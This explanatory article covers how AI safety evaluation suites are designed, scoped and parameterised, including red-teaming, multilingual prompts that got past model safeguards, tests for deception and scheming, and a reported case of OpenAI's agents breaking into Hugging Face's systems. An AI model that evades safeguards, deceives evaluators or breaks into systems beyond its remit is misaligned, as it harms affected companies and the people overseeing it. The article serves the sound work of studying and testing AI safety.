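# AI safety evaluation suites: how their scope is justified and who is accountable for their design

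## What an evaluation suite is and what it is for

An AI safety evaluation suite is a collection of tests that an organisation assembles to inform one decision about the risks of an AI system. Usually the decision is whether to release a new model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A suite might contain exam questions in biology, hacking exercises on a closed network, sessions in which experts try to make the model misbehave, and trials with human volunteers. The developer, a government institute or another outside body runs the tests, and the developer then releases, restricts, delays or repairs the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing and fixing that leads up to the release decision.

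### Evaluations, benchmarks and red-teaming

An evaluation is a procedure that gives an AI system defined tasks under stated conditions and scores what it does, though people in the field use the term loosely. The glossary of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "evaluation" for any systematic assessment of an AI system, but some people use the word only for benchmarks, and the industry shorthand "evals" can mean either.

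Suppose a developer worries that its new chatbot could help someone without scientific training make a dangerous virus. The developer could give the chatbot a benchmark, such as several hundred fixed multiple-choice questions on virology, and count the right answers. Because every model gets the same questions, the developer can compare this year's chatbot with last year's. It could also ask a few virologists to spend a week trying to get the chatbot to answer questions it refuses, switching to a new approach whenever one fails. This is red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. Or the developer could run an uplift study, in which two groups of volunteers do the same planning exercise, one with the chatbot and the other with only a search engine, and compare how they do. Each of these is an evaluation, and together they form an evaluation suite when the developer uses the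 results to decide whether to release the chatbot.

The results cannot be added into a single score, because they measure different things. A score of 80% on the virology questions estimates how the chatbot performs on that fixed set. If the virologists get past the refusals twelve times, the developer learns that the refusals can fail and how. But because the virologists were looking for weak spots, their count does not show how often ordinary users would meet the same failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) states that red-teaming cannot estimate how common a failure is without a sampling model, which describes how the prompts that testers tried relate to the prompts that people send.

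Uplift studies measure what a person can do with the model, which is closer to the real worry. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes whether a model is capable from whether it is useful to someone with bad intentions. But human subjects also add noise to the results. CSET describes a 2024 RAND study in which Mouton, Lucas and Guest examined the planning of biological attacks and found that differences in participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did.

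### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what stops it

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. Safeguard tests measure how well protections such as trained refusals, output filters and user monitoring work. For the virology chatbot, a capability test checks whether it can correctly explain how to grow the virus, a propensity test checks whether it tends to deceive users or offer dangerous help unasked, and a safeguard test checks whether a determined user can get the instructions despite the protections.

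A suite that measures only capabilities leaves out how likely a system is to cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for measuring both capabilities and propensities, because capabilities show which harms are possible and propensities show how likely the system is to cause them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive arrangement but still produce poor ones because it has a gender or age bias.

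They also show why the two need different mathematics. The standard model of a capability, which they take from the theory of human testing, gives the chance of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little, so the formula gets a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

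P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

with A a constant that brings the peak up to 1. Take a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth $15 on average, against $10 and $5 for the others. A reckless system grabs at the $500, a timid one settles for the $10, and only a system whose appetite for risk lies between the limits chooses well.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of a trait and found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-back tasks. Propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. However, the traits were mild: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and willingness to make claims about things one does not know. The experiment makes it plausible that evaluators can measure propensities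 properly, but it does not show whether they can do so for deception or sabotage, which a model might have reason to hide. There is also a practical obstacle in that, according to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), current safety assessments consist mostly of questionnaires for language models, and an answer to "what would you do?" is weak evidence about an agent, a system that takes actions through software tools.

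In practice, suites have tended to focus on capability. In a joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the AI safety institutes of the American and British governments, describe their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered three areas of capability (biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development) and the effectiveness of safeguards. Propensity was not a separate area.

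### From a threat to a decision

Work on a suite usually starts from a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm through an AI system, and how. A crude example is an untrained person using a chatbot to make a virus. The evaluators then infer, sometimes through many steps, what abilities that route to harm would require and which of them the AI system might supply.

Nobody can safely test whether a chatbot helps amateurs to build a bioweapon, so evaluators write proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the dangerous one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen, which an amateur takes with the model's help. Evaluators who use a proxy are assuming that success at it goes along with success at the real task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating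 frontier AI systems* advises that prompts should read like a beginner's if the threat is a beginner. The institute's staff had also found that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so they would not take a low score in one area as reassurance about the rest.

The evaluators run the tasks and score them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a procedure in which they convert each score into a probability that the model can solve the task. Because time is short at this stage, the UK AI Security Institute piloted a tiered system. It starts with automated tests, which take a few days. If the results are worrying, staff spend one or two weeks investigating more closely by hand. A serious finding there leads to full red-teaming and perhaps human trials over several weeks.

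The last step is to compare the result with a capability threshold, the level at which the decision-maker has agreed to treat a capability as dangerous. Developers cannot test a model continuously while they train it, so they set a warning level below the threshold, with the margin measured in computing power or months. If a model reaches the warning level, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, limit who may use it or postpone the release. The UK AI Security Institute wanted evaluators to settle in advance which results count as crossing the threshold, but described this as a goal it had not yet reached. Otherwise, the people who want to release the model can decide what counts as a bad result after seeing it.

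### Who takes part

Developers write and run evaluations in-house and decide how to act on the results. They also bring in third-party evaluators, organisations that test or review a model and are neither its developer nor its regulator. In November 2025 OpenAI said it wants them to provide independent evaluations in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of its own methods, and probing by subject experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says third-party evaluators can also provide extra capacity when a developer is short of staff or expertise.

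Government institutes design and run their own tests. They can draw on national-security information that private evaluators lack, and they sometimes hire contractors. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announces an agreement under which the company and the American institute would develop tests together. Scale would run them, and each developer could choose whether to share its results with the institute. Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how far models can act on their own, and SecureBio tests what they can do in biology. Regulators mainly use evaluation work done by others. The European AI Office, which oversees the largest models under the European Union's AI Act, receives technical assistance from METR.

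METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure model use. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The consulting firm Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also promotes Anthropic's products to other firms under a separate business relationship. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

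Many of the people who rely on a suite, including business customers, ministers and the public, have no part in it. They mostly see a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. NPR found that these reports can include little detail about how the developer reached its results.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A landlord hires a heating engineer to check the boiler in a rented flat. The engineer is responsible for the check because it is her task. She is accountable to her licensing body, which can ask why she passed the boiler and withdraw her licence if she has no good answer. If the boiler leaks and the tenants fall ill, a court may hold the landlord liable, which means he has a duty to provide legal redress, in this case compensation, even though he never touched the boiler.

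When an AI model is evaluated, responsibility and accountability can fall to different people. Whoever writes the virology questions is responsible for them, but accountability requires a second party with the power to impose consequences, and arrangements described as accountable often fall short of this. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions, and that outside evaluators will publish reasoned conclusions because some of the evidence is too sensitive to release. This provides explanation and justification, but not consequences. Under the terms that Reuters reported, METR can publish its findings and dispute redactions in public, but those terms include no power to delay a release, so any consequences have to come from customers, investors, governments or courts. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November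 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and its attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Why the subject became pressing in 2026

For some years developers justified their releases by arguing that a model that does badly on a biology quiz cannot be much help in building a bioweapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained that by early 2025 this argument was becoming harder to make. Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the part about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer cite a low score as reassurance and has to show that its safeguards hold,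 which is harder. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described the same problem in cybersecurity, where many leading models were scoring highly on the routine tests.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's model Astra. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

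In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and the quality of testing became a political matter. In September, executives of six companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access was much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

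More access will not by itself make the tests informative. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the test settings. He does not consider the testing worthless, however, because he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. A suite's value depends on things its scores do not show. These include why its designers tested for some harms and not others, and who set the number of trials, the tools and the pass marks. It also matters how far a good result supports the claim that a model is safe, and whether the result still holds once real users have the model. Other open questions are what evaluators should write down before they begin, who checks it, who should choose the tests, and who is accountable when the tests miss something or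 cause damage themselves.

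## Deriving the tests and setting their scope

Derivation is the process of choosing tests to inform a decision. It is traceable when an outsider can follow the designers' reasons from any test in the suite back to the decision and see what the designers left out. The suite's scope is the range of harms, capabilities, users, languages and settings that its tests cover.

Designers who skip this work can end up measuring the wrong thing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CSAW, a public hacking competition whose puzzles several research teams have used to measure AI models' skill at cyber attacks. One puzzle amounts to finding a path through a maze with a standard search method. Solving it takes some knowledge of computer science, but that knowledge is little help to an attacker.

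### From a decision to a test

In a paper written at Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular, Gekker and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a decision through a threat model, a risk scenario, a critical capability and a threshold to the evaluation itself. In their example, a decision-maker, such as a government official, has to allow or refuse the deployment of an AI system and fears that it would enable software developers with no cybersecurity training to attack critical infrastructure.

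The official first settles how the results will inform the decision. In the example, experts study the results before anyone decides, so the tests can report more than pass or fail. The official also considers only the coming year and one country. These assumptions reduce the number of tests needed. If the country has no nuclear plants, the suite needs no tests about them. Attacks on plants across the border are also out of scope, even if the same AI system is sold there.

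The threat model here is untrained developers who attack with the system's help. A risk scenario adds details such as the target and the timing. For the official, Gekker and colleagues assume that every type of infrastructure matters but that the attacker is a developer who works at the plant. The suite can then ignore outsiders who would have to break in.

Next, the official asks which abilities would make a critical difference to this insider. Such an ability might remove a bottleneck, take over the hardest part of the work, or let him attack on a much larger scale. A developer at the plant can already program and knows roughly how its systems fit together, so help with those things adds little danger. He also doesn't need help researching the target from outside. Gekker and colleagues settle on lateral movement, which means moving from one computer on a network to more important ones while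 keeping the ability to run malicious code.

The last step before designing the test is to set the threshold. Code that basic security products would catch is unlikely to do much damage on a monitored network, so a sensible threshold takes those products into account. Gekker and colleagues propose that the system crosses the threshold if, 10% of the time, it can write code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server. The official can define this threshold relative to the security products that the country requires at such plants, including those due to be installed within the year. A test based on these decisions would put the AI system on one machine in a closed copy of a plant's network, with the required products running, and count how often its code reaches a server and wipes it.

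The 10% figure is a working assumption and does not follow from the earlier steps. At a 10% chance of success per attempt, an insider who could make ten independent attempts unnoticed would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If his first failure set off an alarm and he lost his access, his chance would be only 10%. To justify the figure, the official would need to know how many attempts an insider gets.

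Gekker and colleagues set three requirements for a threshold. It must be reasonably convenient to measure, and experts must be able to agree from the results on whether the model has crossed it. It must also correspond strongly to the threat, so that the designers can say why a model above the line makes the harm more likely. The 10% line does well on measurement and agreement, but its connection to the threat is weaker until someone specifies the number of attempts. Irregular's earlier guide, *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, explains why designers should debate the threshold early. Disagreement during design can make the tests less useful, but disagreement over the results is much worse. For the same reason, the firm prefers capability thresholds to risk thresholds. The link between capability and risk is complicated, and designers should work it out before testing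 starts.

Each cut in the example chain is reasonable, but together they leave a test that covers only one skill, one type of attacker, one country and one year. A good result supports claims only within those limits, which is easy to forget when the result appears as one line in a summary. Gekker and colleagues offer the method as practitioners' advice and leave experimental validation to future work, so the case for it rests on its logic and their experience.

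### Building a suite out of tests

The official would learn very little from one test of lateral movement. Software has too many kinds of weakness for any suite to include them all, and even a change in code style can alter a model's success rate, so designers have to sample. For a suite on finding vulnerabilities, Gekker and colleagues advise varying the type of flaw, the context of the attack and the programming language, in case models suddenly improve in one of these areas and not the others.

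They also want the tests to overlap. A capable model may fail a task for a trivial reason, and a weak one may pass by luck, so the suite needs several tests of roughly the same skill. Each of these leaves less of a fixed budget for testing other skills. Gekker and colleagues ask how many similar tasks a model must fail before evaluators can conclude that it would fail the rest, but they do not give a number.

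Designers also need to plan how difficult the tests are, and set some at the warning level below the threshold. The scoring has to make sense to the people who use the results, who may not be specialists, and a single overall score is hard to construct. Whether a model that succeeds at 5% of the tasks is dangerous depends on the threat. An insider who needs one way through one network might find 5% enough, while a criminal who sells an attack tool to hundreds of customers needs it to work far more often.

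Designers first have to choose which kind of risk to measure. Absolute risk is the direct risk from the AI system. Marginal risk is what the system adds to the existing risk, given that attackers already have search engines, public hacking tools and other resources. Residual risk, as Gekker and colleagues define it, is the increase in risk assuming nobody gets past the system's safeguards.

The choice changes both the tests and the conclusion. To assess absolute risk, the official could measure what the system's code does on the copied network. To assess marginal risk, the official would also need to know how developers manage without the system, perhaps from a comparison group. An AI system could then look dangerous when judged by absolute risk but harmless when judged by marginal risk, because a rival product already offers the same help. That is a fair reason for a single company to release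 it, but if every company counts the others' products as part of the background, the total risk keeps rising even though each release adds little. Residual risk, on this definition, is measured on the assumption that the safeguards hold, so a suite that reports it also needs a separate test of how easily a determined user can get past them.

Designers should also estimate a suite's shelf life, the period for which its results will be useful. They can then plan upkeep or set a deadline for a replacement. The official's suite will be useful for a year at most, because the country's plants will have changed their security products by then. Progress in AI can shorten a suite's shelf life further, as it did with the biology test Lab-Bench.

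### Starting from a law, a benchmark or an incident

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree on the need for a clear objective. They left open whether evaluations should use a risk model (a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm), because some evaluations are not designed to measure risk.

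One alternative is to start from a list of risks that the law provides. The European Union's Code of Practice, which turns the EU AI Act into concrete commitments for developers of the largest models, lists harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. A developer who works from such a list cannot quietly drop a category, and outsiders can compare one developer's suite with another's. But "cyber offence" does not specify an attacker, a target or a threshold, so the designers still have to complete most of the steps in the chain themselves.

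Evaluators can also use existing benchmarks. This takes little work, and earlier results give the scores some context. NAAIMES wrote its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), largely for outside evaluators who work this way. It asks them to write down what each benchmark is supposed to measure, read some of the questions themselves, and check whether the model may have seen the answers in training. They should also say whether the benchmark measures the ability they care about, measures something related to it, or only helps to predict an outcome. NAAIMES warns that deciding to grade by machine pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. An evaluator who starts from existing benchmarks inherits that bias, and the scope then reflects what earlier researchers found convenient.

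Evaluators can also start from what people do with a system, or from what has already gone wrong. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends this for finished products. A model that tends to make things up might invent a historical fact. The same fault might lead a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, or an agent with more freedom to pay out the wrong refund. The evaluators list the product's features, how each could fail and which failures the safeguards do not address. They then map the categories of use and choose test cases from each. For software that writes up medical consultations, Singapore AISI would use summaries of conversations between doctors and patients instead of multiple-choice questions.

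Tests based on past incidents are realistic, but they tend to miss kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. Before the summer of 2026, evaluators working from such incidents would have had little reason to test whether a developer's own agents might break into another company's systems. Evaluators using a threat model could have covered that possibility earlier, if they had thought of it.

### What happens when benchmarks meet a legal list

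Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well popular benchmarks cover the EU's list. They looked at which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report in their public documents. They excluded coding and mathematics tests, chose five of the rest, and added a newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. More than half of the 194,955 questions in these six benchmarks come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 30% come from BBQ, a test of social bias.

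Prandi and colleagues sorted the questions by the 13 capabilities and nine propensities they took from the Code. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three AI models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the full set.

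| Category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
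| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares are averages that weight each benchmark equally, regardless of size. They add up to more than 100% because a question can belong to several categories. The benchmarks also had no questions on collusion or conflict between AI systems.

Some of the large numbers overstate coverage. Most of the questions under hallucination are MMLU exam questions, where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination even if it only reflects missing knowledge. Most of those under images and sound are text questions that describe a picture. The Code does not link the categories to its four risks, so Prandi and colleagues did this by hand. They report coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of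 control. The 88.2% depends on treating hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation. It also sums categories that can share questions, so it may count some questions twice.

If only 17 of almost 195,000 questions concern CBRN weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the high kappa is almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognises the rare categories. Prandi and colleagues argue that gaps this large would survive a good deal of error, which is plausible for benchmarks made of exam questions. But the choice of benchmarks also matters. Their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a test by SecureBio, which they did not include. They acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from groups such as METR and Apollo. In 2024, the American and British institutes tested a Claude model on AI development, a category for which the six benchmarks had no questions.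 The study is good evidence that an evaluator could not build an adequate suite from these benchmarks alone, but weak evidence about the suites that developers use.

In August 2025, Prandi and colleagues could still write that self-replication and automated AI research might be "nascent or theoretical" in deployed systems. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and loss of control was no longer a remote risk. The guidance for evaluators has also improved. NAAIMES now asks anyone who borrows a benchmark to show how it relates to the objective. A suite built only on MMLU and BBQ would fail that step for most of the EU's list. However, this guidance covers automated tests that mostly measure capability, and it leaves out propensities and agents, where many of the gaps are. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*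 (2026), the network plans to give agents particular attention next.

### Choosing when time and money are short

A full derivation usually produces more tests than anyone can run. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published advice on which to keep. The institute opened in January 2025 and unites four public bodies, including LNE, the French measurement laboratory (LNE, 2025). According to UK AISI's summary of the advice, evaluators should first establish which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests and work up to heavier ones, much as in the UK institute's tiered system, and state the limitations in their report.

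Asking whether a result would change the next step helps the official choose which tests to include. Suppose the official would refuse deployment if and only if the AI system could move through a plant's network. A test of how much the system knows about the history of malware could not affect that decision, so the official can drop it. If no result would stop a release, no test meets this standard, and the decision-maker is at fault for running a bad process.

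Starting with light tests is harder to defend as a general rule, because it works only if a light test reliably detects the danger. A quiz about network security may miss a system that can hack well but explains it badly, and the evaluators would then stop testing when they should have continued. Before using a light test as a filter, they need some evidence that it catches dangerous models.

The same shortage forces a choice between depth and breadth. Gekker and colleagues say a suite can try to cover one critical capability fully, for example every category of memory exploit, or test several aspects of a scenario lightly. They add that a single excellent test is rarely conclusive, and that many poor ones are usually no better. Singapore AISI suggests first running a small sample across the categories, then using the results to decide where to expand. The cost of computing and repeated runs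 also limits a suite's scope.

### Declaring what the suite leaves out

Designers can disclose whatever they cut. NAAIMES asks evaluators to state the scope of what they measure and to acknowledge the aspects they exclude. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes more specifically that anyone who releases a benchmark should state which languages, jurisdictions and deployment contexts it does and does not represent, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the omissions matter. The declaration for the official's suite might state that it covers only employed developers and only plants in the official's country, that its results are valid for one year, and that all its prompts are in English.

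A test's scope should mention English because safeguards can work less well in other languages. Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A translation program produced the non-English versions, and a second AI model judged whether each response was unsafe. He set aside 25 requests about copyright because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba, which made its refusals look better than they were. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across the other five languages.

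Gaikwad calls this an existence proof, and it should be treated as no more than that. The result concerns one small model, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six responses behind the highest Yoruba figure. His significance test (p = 0.0013) also treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five translations. Still, finding failures that the English test had missed took only about two hours on a consumer computer. An evaluator with almost no budget could run such a check before deciding to leave a language out of scope. The international network has agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from place to place.

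Declaring a gap in a test suite's coverage does not close it. Gaikwad notes that from 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. The rule was written down, so anyone could have seen the gap, but it still lasted sixteen years. The agency then issued a guideline that set a standing expectation that trials would include women. A declaration helps if somebody reads it and can insist on more testing. One drawback is that it tells attackers which languages nobody has tested, though they can find this out by trying a few.

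### A harm that nobody listed

Designers can declare only the exclusions they have thought of. Suppose the official's suite gives a reassuring result and the AI system goes on sale. A technician at a water plant, who means no harm, asks it how to restart a pump. He follows a confident but wrong answer, and a town loses its water supply. The suite had no test for this because its threat model began with an attacker. The declaration would not have listed this case as an exclusion either, because the designers had never considered it.

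A traceable derivation helps after such an accident because an investigator can see that the threat model left out the harm, and can ask which other harms involve no attacker. But it gives no warning beforehand, and more testing of lateral movement would not have helped. Gaikwad makes the same point about automated red-teaming, in which programs generate and refine attacks. It often beats human testers at finding failures within a set list of harms, but it cannot detect that the list is incomplete.

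He draws a parallel with cryptography, where for about two decades researchers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against banks' cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and the exploitation of human procedures, rather than errors in the proofs. Researchers with different backgrounds later found further attacks that the mathematicians had not considered, such as recovering a secret key from how long a computer takes to use it.

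Another of his examples, the pulse oximeter, is less clear-cut. These clips estimate blood oxygen through the skin and can miss dangerously low levels. A 2020 study found that this happened to Black patients at nearly three times the rate of white patients, because manufacturers had calibrated the devices mostly on people with light skin. Researchers had already documented the effect in 2005, but the people who could have changed the test did not act on it. When a developer says nobody could have foreseen a harm, it is worth asking whether users, doctors or plant technicians had already described it.

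Reports from the field can add missing harms to the list, and Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent. In an earlier study, prompts in less common languages got past GPT-4's safeguards in 79% of attempts, far above the 9.3% in his own test, though the models and methods differ. But he objects that the reports are skewed. Incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so a ruined water supply in Ohio is more likely to enter one than the same accident in rural Nigeria. Faster updates would then deepen coverage of harms that already get attention.

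Gaikwad proposes to measure separately how thoroughly evaluators search the harms on their list and how quickly they find harms that were not on it. Automation suits the search, but finding new harms calls for people who know the places where the system will operate. For UbuntuGuard, a benchmark for African languages, 155 African experts in various fields wrote the queries. Gaikwad says the case for bringing in local evaluators would be much weaker if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found local harms as often as they did.

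This kind of open-ended search fits badly with INESIA's advice, because nobody can say in advance which result would change the decision. An evaluator who applies the filter strictly will cut it first. One way around this is to set aside a fixed share of the testing time for people from outside the design team, and to judge their work over several releases by how many new harms it adds to the threat model. The official could have spent a day of that time with the water plant's technicians, one of whom might well have asked about the pump.

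## Choosing the parameters of a suite

A suite's parameters are the settings under which evaluators run and score it. Two laboratories could run the official's network test on the same AI system and reach opposite verdicts because they chose different parameters. One might test a version that refuses suspicious requests, with a small computing budget and a single attempt, while the other tests a version that refuses nothing, with twenty times the budget and fifty attempts. Evaluators can justify a setting by the threat, based on what the attacker would have, or by the precision that the decision needs.

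### Number of trials

Suppose the AI system never reaches the server. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, evaluators rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit is

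p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. The official needs 29 runs without a failure to bring the limit below 10%.

The same formula works when the evaluator counts prompts and the bad event is a harmful answer. If 250 prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper limit on the rate is about 1.2%, so as many as one such prompt in 84 could still produce one. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000 prompts with no harmful answers. The rate worth ruling out depends on how the product is used. At a million risky requests a day, a rate of 1.2% means 12,000 harmful answers daily.

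### Similar prompts

The formula assumes independent trials, and test prompts rarely are. Designers often write a few dozen requests and rephrase each one several times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the extra versions add little information. The usual correction gives an effective sample size of

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. At ρ = 0 every prompt counts in full, and at ρ = 1 each group counts as a single prompt. Take 250 prompts in 25 groups of 10, with ρ = 0.5. The effective sample is 250/5.5, or about 45, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 1.2% to about 6%.

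Writing more versions of the same requests adds little to the effective sample size. With 20 versions of each of 25 requests, the evaluator has 500 prompts but an effective sample of only 48. With 10 versions of each of 50 requests, the evaluator still has 500 prompts, but the effective sample is 91.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, the correlation between answers to questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, so several thousand questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model that scores 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

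An evaluator therefore has to justify a value for ρ as well as for n, ideally from earlier results. That is difficult with few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that many evaluated sets draw on only 2 to 10 sources, and that pilot studies in medicine are usually too small to estimate the correlation well. Putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is also only an approximation, because the exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials. Evaluators should therefore report both the limit for the actual count and the limit from a model that includes the correlation.

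### Harms too rare for a benchmark

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out which claims of safety a clean benchmark result can support at all. She compares two hypotheses: that a model does harm at an unsafe rate p, and that it does so at an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the unsafe hypothesis by

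Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

If Λ₀ is 0.1, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a tenth of what they were. An evaluator who wants Λ₀ to be no higher than some value τ, and who can afford at most N prompts, can do it only for harms with a rate above about

p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

Kaur's first theorem shows that for harm rates above this boundary, some feasible number of clean prompts is always enough. At a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. Her second theorem shows that for rates below the boundary, no feasible benchmark is enough, however varied its prompts. With 100,000 prompts and a target of halving the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000.

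Both theorems assume roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers as harmful raises p and may move a harm above the boundary. This helps only if borderline answers are a good indicator of dangerous ones. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons risk lies below the boundary, because the true rates are largely unknown.

The mathematics, as she acknowledges, is elementary and decades old. Her contribution is a calculation that a developer can do before testing, while the design can still be changed. She also corrects the view that benchmarks prove nothing. But her claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure needs qualifying. On 520 prompts, the unsafe model, with a harm rate of 1%, would produce about five harmful answers on average, and the acceptable one between two and three. A single harmful answer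 is therefore evidence for the acceptable model, and a clean result is stronger evidence for it.

Kaur then applied the calculation to eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight have at least that many. At a rate of 0.1%, none of them has enough. A model with that rate would get a clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time.

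Comparing two models is harder. If one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another half as often, the eight suites would have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur used only the size of each suite and assumed the harm rates, so her analysis reveals little about the quality of the prompts. One of the eight, XSTest, measures whether models refuse harmless requests, so it would not reveal harmful answers at any size.

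Skilled red-teaming is one of two possible ways around the boundary. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts do at a harm rate of 0.1%. However, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. The 90% also has to be estimated, for example by running the same campaign against a model already known to be unsafe.

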